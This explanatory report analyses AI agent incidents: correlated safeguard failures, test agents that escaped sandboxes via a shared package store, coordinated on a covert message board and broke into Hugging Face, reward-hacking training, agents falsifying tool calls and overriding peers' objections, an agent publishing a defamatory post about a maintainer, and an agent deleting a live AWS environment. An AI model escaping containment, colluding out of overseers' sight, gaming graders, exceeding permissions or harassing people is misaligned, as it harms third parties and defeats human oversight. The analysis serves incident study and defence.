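In Anthropic's experiment, people and the classifier judged the same commands, so the results show whether their failures were independent. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands it should have blocked, and people caught 6 of those, or 5%. Of the 937 that it blocked, people caught 137, or 15%. The commands that got past the classifier were therefore also harder for people to spot. Adding these reviewers behind the classifier would have cut misses from 116 to 110.

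One safeguard's failure can also weaken another directly. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action before. A user's careless approval can therefore lead the classifier to allow a later action that it should block.

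Several safeguards can also fail together because they depend on the same person. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and did not compensate by using more safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. An operator in a hurry may therefore weaken the approval step and also neglect the log.

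Cost pressure across a company can weaken several safeguards at once. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined seven techniques for making AI models safe and seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. One condition was an unwillingness to accept the "safety tax", meaning the money or performance that safety costs. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these conditions. In their hypothetical example, ten techniques each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Their analysis is theoretical and concerns the training and design of models more than the safeguards around an agent, but cost pressure affects both.

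Using AI models to check other AI models adds another shared cause of failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes software that similar models write, defend and test. The models that defend and test the software tend to overlook the same flaws that the first model tends to introduce. The paper cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself. If this continues, better models will make each check stronger but the checks less independent.

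Developers can reduce the overlap by giving the checks different information. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway its decision. It also does not receive the web pages and files that the agent has read, so instructions hidden there cannot influence it directly. A separate program scans that material. However, the classifier and the agent were both Claude models, and the experiment with the testers suggests that even a person and a model have trouble with some of the same commands. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI also concluded that controls must be independent of one another.

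### Can an extra safeguard make an accident more likely?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however many safeguards their owners add. These systems are interactively complex, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning a change in one part reaches the others before anyone can step in. A new safeguard is another part, with its own faults and effects on the rest, and it can also encourage people to take more risks.

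*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an example from the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, so part of the core melted.

Users sometimes turn off safeguards that interfere with their work. A sandbox may block a legitimate task, such as running a project's tests, and the scaffold then offers to rerun the command outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers lead some users to turn the sandbox off altogether. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

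Lorin Hochstein, a reliability engineer at Airbnb, proposed a similar pattern for large computer systems in *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (2017). Hochstein's conjecture is that once a system is fairly reliable, most of its major incidents involve either an attempt to fix a minor problem or a component meant to improve reliability. Amazon's storage service S3, for example, failed in February 2017 after someone intervened to find out why its billing system was slow. The PocketOS deletion also fits, since the agent was trying to repair a credential mismatch.

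In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Hochstein applies this reasoning to agents that look after computer systems. The software developer Boris Tane had proposed that agents respond first when something breaks and call a person only if they cannot fix it. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases. He worries about the rare case where a fault is too complicated for the agent, but the agent tries to repair it anyway and makes it worse. The people who then take over have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has changed, perhaps while the agent is still making changes.

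Hochstein predicts such an incident but does not claim that one has already happened. The prediction is plausible because the agent needs broad permissions to make repairs, and because people find an agent's behaviour harder to anticipate than a colleague's. Tane's plan depends on the agent recognising when it cannot solve a problem, but the agents in the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues often failed to notice even the damage they had caused.

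Dulac and colleagues accept much of Perrow's argument but reject his conclusion that people should not build such systems when an accident would be extremely serious. They argue that the only safety measure he considered was redundancy, which means adding more devices to do the same job. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the connections between its parts. Air traffic control is safe partly because controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake in time. Lifeboats are useful whatever sinks the ship, so people can limit the effects of an accident without foreseeing every cause.

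For agents, the equivalents are a payment key with a spending limit, a test database with no connection to the live one, and a backup held under a separate account. None of these depends on interpreting what the agent is doing, so they add few new interactions. Perrow's objection applies more strongly to a classifier, a monitoring agent or a repair agent, each of which can misjudge a situation in its own way. Classifiers are still worth using, since Anthropic's caught far more than people did, but they should not replace a simple limit where one would be enough.

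Another reply is to accept that such accidents will happen. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) argues that society may reasonably prefer occasional accidents to rebuilding a technology, and can learn from each one. For example, the 1988 Morris worm, a student's experiment that disabled about a tenth of the machines on the early internet, led to the first computer emergency response team. This argument is reasonable for accidents that people can recover from and investigate, but less reassuring to third parties who bear the losses that others learn from.

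Simple safeguards also have limits. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 test tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject it in the other 3. But the software behind this simple idea is complex, and it protects only files on the user's own computer, so it would not have stopped the command that the PocketOS agent sent to Railway.

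Exceptions can also undo a simple rule. A £5,000 limit on the building firm's bank key would have stopped the £48,000 payment, but the firm occasionally receives invoices that large and needs to pay them. If it keeps a second key without a limit in a file that the agent can read, the first key's limit protects very little.

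## How did OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face after earlier warnings?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was internal, with some safeguards switched off, and no customer was using the agents. The incident still belongs with failures of deployed agents because the agents escaped the test and entered another company's servers.

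The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. Most of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model, and a few ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

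OpenAI trained the models, started the agents and hosted the service they misused, while Hugging Face was a third party. At PocketOS, by contrast, several companies controlled the layers that failed.

### From a note in May to a break-in in July

The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, so OpenAI let them install software from Artifactory, a store for software packages that it ran on its own servers. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, the trouble began there during training in May, when an agent needed a file it could not reach and saved a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the package store as a message board.

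| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights in Artifactory and scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
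| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level break-in and rebuilt the service, which erased the message board |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not know |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Read Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in and asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
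| 19 July | Gained administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster | A monitoring alert started an investigation, and staff began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | Connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

The agents got in by using credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after first running code on one server, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

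Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The reconstruction starts earlier because it includes the stage when the agents moved through other organisations' systems, including an application belonging to a customer of the cloud host Modal.

OpenAI learned of its part in the break-in only because the agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. While investigating the alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and its records also contained the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI says the attack on its own systems did not contribute to the one on Hugging Face.

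### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new message board, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had not said in its own report how many took part, but it called the figure of about 700 accurate, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

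Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Within hours of meeting on the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but the research paper about ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. Early accounts, such as one in Fortune (2026), explained the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers to the test.

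OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. An agent could have submitted its forged flag and received full marks, with the cheat recorded as a successful hack. Keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

The agents divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others persuaded agents that were about to run out of time to try experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would help the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it.

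Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But objections did not always last. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board, and the first continued as if it now had permission.

### Training that rewarded the wrong methods

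OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. When the company reviewed past training, it found that the model had also been rewarded for going outside its tasks, a form of reward hacking. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and earned the reward. In another, an agent told to recreate a hidden program broke into where it was stored and copied it.

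Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents did not become much more frequent, but serious forms of it, such as sharing data, rose sharply. One would expect these trends if the rewards taught the behaviour, but the evidence comes from OpenAI's own analysis and does not show how the model would have behaved without those rewards.

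The test then gave the agents many tasks they could not complete. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

A task that no model has solved may still be possible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. That would be at least 269 tasks, more than the 198 that OpenAI's models never solved. Either the estimate is too high or the models got some of their correct answers in some other way.

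OpenAI let some agents reason for much longer than its products allow, and the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and find the message board. The agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, though that would have been the right response. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

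The agents' instructions did not permit what they did. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions clearly told each agent to use only the intended weakness and warned that it would fail if it used another method. The agents discussed this rule at length and worked to get round it. OpenAI has not published the exact wording of the instructions (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

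### One service behind several safeguards

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Artifactory weakened both barriers because it had internet access and every agent could leave traces in it. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to go online, but the agent then reached the internet through Artifactory. In common-cause failure terms, this shared service was the coupling factor.

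Many research jobs also used the same Artifactory credential. It let the agents post their first notes without exploiting a security flaw, and in June they used it as a starting point for gaining administrator rights. A narrower credential would have helped only in part. Wijk and colleagues found that agents could post on the July message board with the minimum access needed to install packages. To prevent that, OpenAI would have had to stop agents from seeing what other agents did in Artifactory.

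After the outage, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights and restricted the requests they could make. Within about a day of the restart, agents were reaching the internet through a different flaw and leaving messages by a new method. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first message board was in use, and it thinks this training probably made it easier for the agents to come up with the idea of leaving messages. Erasing the board did not remove what the model had learned, so in Reason's terms OpenAI had dealt with the latest active failure but left a latent condition in the model.

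OpenAI had AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its training runs and most of its employees' coding agents, but not these tests. The company had a good reason to turn off its hacking filters, since a model that refuses to hack cannot show how well it can hack. That reason does not apply to a monitor that only watches and reports. Security experts argued in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) that closer monitoring, or test computers with no connection to an outside network, could have prevented such escapes or given earlier warning.

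OpenAI's main lesson for security is that each protection needs several overlapping, independent controls to prevent attacks, detect them and limit the damage, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. The company now puts one layer of network isolation around each high-risk sandbox and another around the group of computers it runs on, so a fault in one sandbox or service should no longer open a path to the internet.

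Detection needs the same independence, as the events of 19 July show. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. If agents could use the access they gained to disable the monitoring, one break-in would defeat both prevention and detection.

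Some of OpenAI's planned controls may be less independent than they look. The company wants to use its own models to search for weaknesses in its defences and to monitor other models' reasoning. But models from one company may share blind spots, a problem *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes.

### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

By 7 July, OpenAI staff had seen the message board at least twice, in late May and on 27 June. The company says the leaders handling the early July outage did not know the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. They therefore treated the problem as a break-in through a software flaw, fixed the flaw and restarted the tests. Someone who knew about the board would have had reason to ask how so many separate agents had learned the same trick.

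Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI interrupted the tests in July, and the agents were back on the internet soon after the tests resumed. An earlier stop would have worked only if staff had used the time to connect the alert with what another team had seen in May.

OpenAI's two accounts differ on how serious the lapse was. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a shorter summary published the same day, it wrote "should have", which admits a mistake rather than just a missed opportunity. The company is still reviewing how it handled the signals and has not published the on-call staff's reasons for their advice.

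One possible reason is pressure to keep testing. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that OpenAI and Anthropic were moving too fast to do things well. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* says four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often ran many tests at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up. OpenAI replied that the reports contained "several inaccuracies" but named none. Even if these accounts are accurate, they describe the general pace of work and don't show that anyone let the 27 June run continue to save time.

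Staff may also have underestimated the models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had underestimated their ability to hack real systems (The Next Web, *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*). Staff may have grown used to models breaking out of sandboxes, too. An anonymous employee told TIME that this had happened before and that staff always tried to patch the holes. During a hacking test, an alert about network scanning could look like a sign that the test was working.

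The responders' messages from 27 June would help distinguish these explanations. If they mentioned deadlines, that would suggest pressure, and if they described the scan as normal, that would suggest familiarity. The explanations also call for different remedies. Relieving pressure means making it acceptable to delay a test, whereas a fixed rule can help staff who have stopped noticing a danger.

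OpenAI's new rule expects responders to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, and the responders knew which test had caused it, so they would have had to pause the run under this rule if the company had classed the alert as severe.

### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have prevented it?

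After the incident, OpenAI tested some of the safeguards it uses in its products. It built a new test to measure how often a model compromises computer systems during ExploitGym. Running the model with the scaffold and instructions of an OpenAI product could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also ran its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions, on records from the incident. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

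OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI describes the first two results as preliminary. All three come from tests it ran itself after the incident, when it already knew what had happened. It had also used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting these kinds of behaviour, so the monitors may do worse on new kinds. OpenAI does not say how often auto-review would have interrupted harmless work, which would affect whether staff kept it switched on.

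A hundredfold reduction may also be less reassuring when agents share discoveries. If it had applied directly to the 700 agents in the attack, seven would have remained. One agent found the exposed credentials and later found the first way to extract files from Hugging Face's servers, so seven agents might have been enough to start a break-in, although it would probably have spread more slowly.

OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in and much earlier than the new monitors would have sent one, yet the run continued. The results make it plausible that ordinary product safeguards would have prevented or shortened the attack, but only if staff had also responded differently.

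### A rare coincidence or a deeper problem?

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". It says the tasks were impossible, the model persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents drew it away from its goal.

Such a coincidence is rare only if the three conditions are uncommon and independent. Two of them were probably present from the start, because OpenAI had trained the model to persist and ExploitGym's creators had suggested that some tasks might be impossible. The third was not independent of these two, since agents left their first notes because they were stuck.

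Agents built message boards in May and again in July, and reached the internet both times. On 19 July, another unreleased model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights.

Some critics conclude that the main problem is what the agents were trying to achieve. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, called relying on secure test environments alone a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motivations, will try just as hard to find the remaining holes. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, went further and told The Philadelphia Inquirer that companies unable to contain their systems do not know what they are doing.

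Others mainly blame poor security. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, said the incidents showed how little care had gone into designing and securing the tests. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into real companies during tests. In those cases, a contractor had left internet access open by mistake, and Meta's model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. These incidents show that containment has failed at other AI companies too, but they are weaker evidence of whether other models would work as hard as OpenAI's to escape.

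The evidence doesn't fit "rare" well, because OpenAI had created most of the conditions or could have known about them. There is good evidence for the critics' view on motivation, since the research model's training had rewarded similar behaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol had also searched for credentials and moved them without permission during ordinary work. However, the hundredfold reduction suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the agents' instructions and surroundings.

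It is harder to judge whether agents would keep getting past better security. These agents got past a repaired barrier within about a day, but they faced a shared service and no monitoring of their reasoning. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how they would have done against several independent controls. OpenAI is changing both its security and its training, so it is not treating the incident as only bad luck.

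### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They studied the main message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They estimate that these covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all the records date from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the training in May, the quality of the safeguards, OpenAI's response or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The evidence is therefore uneven. OpenAI, the outside investigators and Hugging Face each studied what the agents did in July, but the public evidence on the advice of 27 June and the gaps in monitoring comes from OpenAI's account and some anonymous remarks to journalists. The security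 firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but it was working for OpenAI.

The investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say the cuts omitted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that they made some drafting and editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

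The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent under study had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them but could not rule it out.

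Some of the records were also unreliable. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, agents had made a tool call appear to do something other than what it did. All the examples the investigators found were small trials of the method, but more extensive or subtle falsification would have been harder to detect.

A fuller investigation could test whether training caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and, ideally, run experiments that leave out parts of it. If a model trained without the rewarded break-ins still tried to escape, those rewards could not be the whole explanation.

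## Why is it hard to establish what caused an incident?

The outside investigators at OpenAI worked under restrictions, but they could study what individual agents did and wrote. After most incidents, the public has only a few visible traces and the account of someone who may have reasons to play down their own part. Better records would settle many disputes about causes, but not all, because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about which of several causes was "the" cause.

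### An agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on a personal computer. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the change answered a "Good first issue", a small request that suits newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because matplotlib requires a person who understands the code to take part in every contribution.

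The agent responded with a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent searched his past contributions and the wider internet for material, accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and presented invented details as facts. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

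The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh reproduces the operator's account in a follow-up post. The operator had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, which protected the operator's personal data but did not protect other people. They had told the agent to schedule its own work, fix bugs and blog about its progress. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

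By this account, the operator did not order the attack or read it before publication. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator replied only "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology to Shambaugh, which begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

Two of the operator's choices made the cause harder to trace. First, the operator rotated among models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did, and as a result no provider's logs contain the whole history. Second, the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack, without explaining why. The agent could edit the file describing its personality throughout that time, so the version the operator later published may differ from the one in use when the agent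 wrote the post.

That file, SOUL.md, began with the statement that the agent was important and "a scientific programming God!" It also included instructions to have strong opinions, to champion free speech and not to "stand down" when it was right. The "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and the file ended with an invitation for the agent to update the text as it learned who it was. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, because it contained none of the tricks people normally use to get round a model's safety training.

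### Three explanations of the attack

Shambaugh gave his own odds on who was behind the post.

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published it without instruction or approval | 75% | Activity day and night, AI-like prose, two long posts produced too fast for a person, the operator's denial, an apology and no further attacks |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | An anonymous operator whose account nobody can check, who could send messages at any time, waited six days to come forward and may have wanted attention |
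| A person posed as an AI | 5% | No known earlier attack of this kind, and a study estimating that people produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents |

The activity record is the best evidence in the case. Shambaugh found that the agent worked at regular intervals for 59 hours and published the attack 8 hours after it started. This makes it very unlikely that a human wrote the post while posing as the agent. The record is much less useful for determining whether an operator told the agent to write the attack or the agent did so without instruction, because an operator could send an instruction in a few seconds. The AI-like prose doesn't help settle this either, since an agent would have written the post in both cases.

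The evidence that the agent acted on its own, rather than at its operator's direction, is mostly about motive. An operator who wanted to cause trouble would probably not have stopped at one attack or let the agent apologise, and had little reason to expect the story to spread. The operator also denies directing the attack, but has an obvious interest in denying it. The agent wrote that its operator had given it guidance only after the attack, but that statement is about as reliable as the PocketOS agent's "confession". Odds of nearly four to one that the agent acted on its own are a reasonable personal judgement on this evidence, though another careful reader could arrive at two to one.

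Agents also vary in how autonomous they are. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of OpenClaw agents, found that most seemingly autonomous actions involved some human oversight, such as a person restarting a failed job or telling the agent to check its email. An operator who wrote "respond how you want" and occasionally read the blog falls between ordering the attack and having no part in it.

Shambaugh divides his 75% between two possibilities: the operator wrote a combative personality file, or the agent made the file more combative by editing it. Misspelled lines such as "Your a scientific programming God!" look like a person wrote them, while others read like a model's writing. The operator did not know when two of the most combative lines were added. Shambaugh thinks the truth is somewhere between the two possibilities.

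He also argues that which explanation is right hardly matters to the public, because personalised harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace in any case. The warning is fair, but the explanations call for different remedies. Making the file read-only would have stopped the agent from making harmful edits to it, but not the operator from writing a combative file. Requiring the operator to approve each post would probably have stopped an attack they did not want, but not one they ordered.

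*No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on how responsibility for AI systems gets lost, concludes that neither the operator nor observers could determine why the agent wrote the attack. Part of that uncertainty comes from missing records. A log of the operator's messages would show whether they ordered the post, and the file's edit history would show how each line got there. Neither would show how much a particular line affected the model. Measuring that would require knowing which of the rotating models wrote the post, then rerunning that model many times with and without the line.

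### "User error, not AI error"

The two sides disputing the cause of an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, agree on more of the facts. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers use. Its four sources said that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

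Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company's shorter version, "user error, not AI error". Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

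Both accounts can be right about a cause. If Kiro deleted the environment, it could do so only because its permissions allowed it. Those broad permissions would have done no harm that day if nothing had tried to delete a live system. The newspaper's sources explain the attempt to delete the environment, and Amazon explains why nothing blocked it.

Amazon argued that any tool could have caused the problem. This is correct about the permissions, since a script or a tired engineer could have misused them too. But to show that AI was irrelevant, Amazon would also have to show that an engineer or a conventional tool was about as likely to delete the environment. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but outsiders cannot check this comparison. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS never published its internal report on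 the cause.

"User error" also describes the problem with access controls too narrowly. An engineer can misuse a permission, but a single engineer does not usually decide whether a change needs a second approval. After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which The Decoder thinks fits poorly with the claim of simple user error. Peer review catches people's mistakes as well as agents', so requiring it does not contradict Amazon's denial that AI was to blame. It does suggest that the company saw a weakness beyond one person's mistake.

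Both sides have a stake in the explanation. Amazon sells Kiro to customers, which gives it a reason not to blame the tool. Engadget reports that Amazon's leaders had set a target of 80% weekly use among employees, and staff who resent that target may be more willing to blame Kiro.

The two sides also disagreed about how many incidents there were. The Financial Times reported a second one, involving another of Amazon's AI tools, and Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. Amazon was therefore denying only that the event affected AWS, but a reader could easily have thought it was denying that the event had happened at all.

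A similar argument followed in March, over outages in Amazon's online store. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. In a second correction, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. It said the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI, and that Amazon's own systems had let a user error do more damage than it should have. Outsiders can't tell whether someone removed the reference because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

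Public databases can make such disputes look settled. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), another of its AI-written monitor entries, mentions Amazon's explanation but attributes the outage to an AI malfunction. Anyone who uses such entries to count AI malfunctions will include this outage. The entry also says Kiro made "unauthorized changes", although the newspaper's sources said engineers had allowed the tool to act.

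### The but-for test and Shapley values

Lawyers apply the but-for test when they ask whether the harm would have happened without a given condition, as with the building firm's layers. Suppose the AWS outage needed four conditions: Kiro chose to delete the environment, its permissions allowed this, no second person had to approve it, and the engineer let it proceed. The published accounts suggest these conditions but don't prove that each was necessary. If each was, removing any one would have prevented the outage, so all four are but-for causes. In that case, Amazon and the newspaper's sources picked different causes from these four.

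The but-for test gives only a yes or no for each condition. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's joint earnings among its members, uses the same information to give each condition a share. To calculate the shares, one adds the conditions one at a time, in every possible order. A condition's share is the fraction of orders in which adding it completes the set required for the harm. If the harm requires four conditions, the last one added always completes the set. Each condition is last in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so each gets a share of 1/4.

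As a formula, let *v*(*S*) be 1 if the conditions in the set *S* are enough for the harm and 0 if they are not. With *n* conditions in total, the share of condition *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of conditions in it.

The two methods give different results when one condition can replace another. Suppose the building firm keeps a second unlimited bank key in a file that the agent can read, and the agent will use whichever key works. Four conditions are now present: the agent's wrong choice (A), the missing approval step (B), the unlimited main key (C) and the second key (D). A wrong payment of £48,000 requires A, B and either C or D.

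| Condition | Passes the but-for test? | Orders in which it completes the harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the agent selects the wrong supplier | Yes | 10 of 24 | 5/12 |
| B: the approval step is off | Yes | 10 of 24 | 5/12 |
| C: the main key has no limit | No | 2 of 24 | 1/12 |
| D: the agent can read a second unlimited key | No | 2 of 24 | 1/12 |

Condition C completes the harm only when A and B come before it and D comes after it, which happens in two of the 24 possible orders: A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D. D also completes the harm in two orders, and A and B do so in 10 each. An investigator who used only the but-for test would conclude that neither key, C or D, mattered, although the payment required at least one of them. Testing C and D as a pair would correct this error, but only if the investigator thought to do so.

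Shapley values can also divide a loss when some conditions only made it larger. In the example of the firm with only one key, leaving aside the bank's warning, suppose that checking accounts weekly instead of monthly would have saved £30,000 of the £48,000. The wrong choice, the missing approval step and the unlimited key would then have caused £18,000 of harm by themselves, so each is assigned a third of that, or £6,000. The other £30,000 also depended on the monthly checks, so each of the four conditions is assigned a quarter of it, or £7,500. The totals are £13,500 for each of the first three conditions and £7,500 for the monthly checks, which add up to £48,000.

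These figures depend on how the investigator lists the conditions. In the AWS example, an investigator could count the broad permissions and the missing second approval as one condition, weak access controls. The outage would then need three conditions instead of four, and Kiro's share would rise from 1/4 to 1/3 without any change in the facts. A company can therefore reduce its apparent share by listing everyone else's failings in finer detail than its own.

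The calculation also requires knowing what would have happened under every combination of conditions. Four conditions make 16 combinations and ten make 1,024, but an incident shows the result of only one. An investigator has to estimate the rest from experiments, records or judgement.

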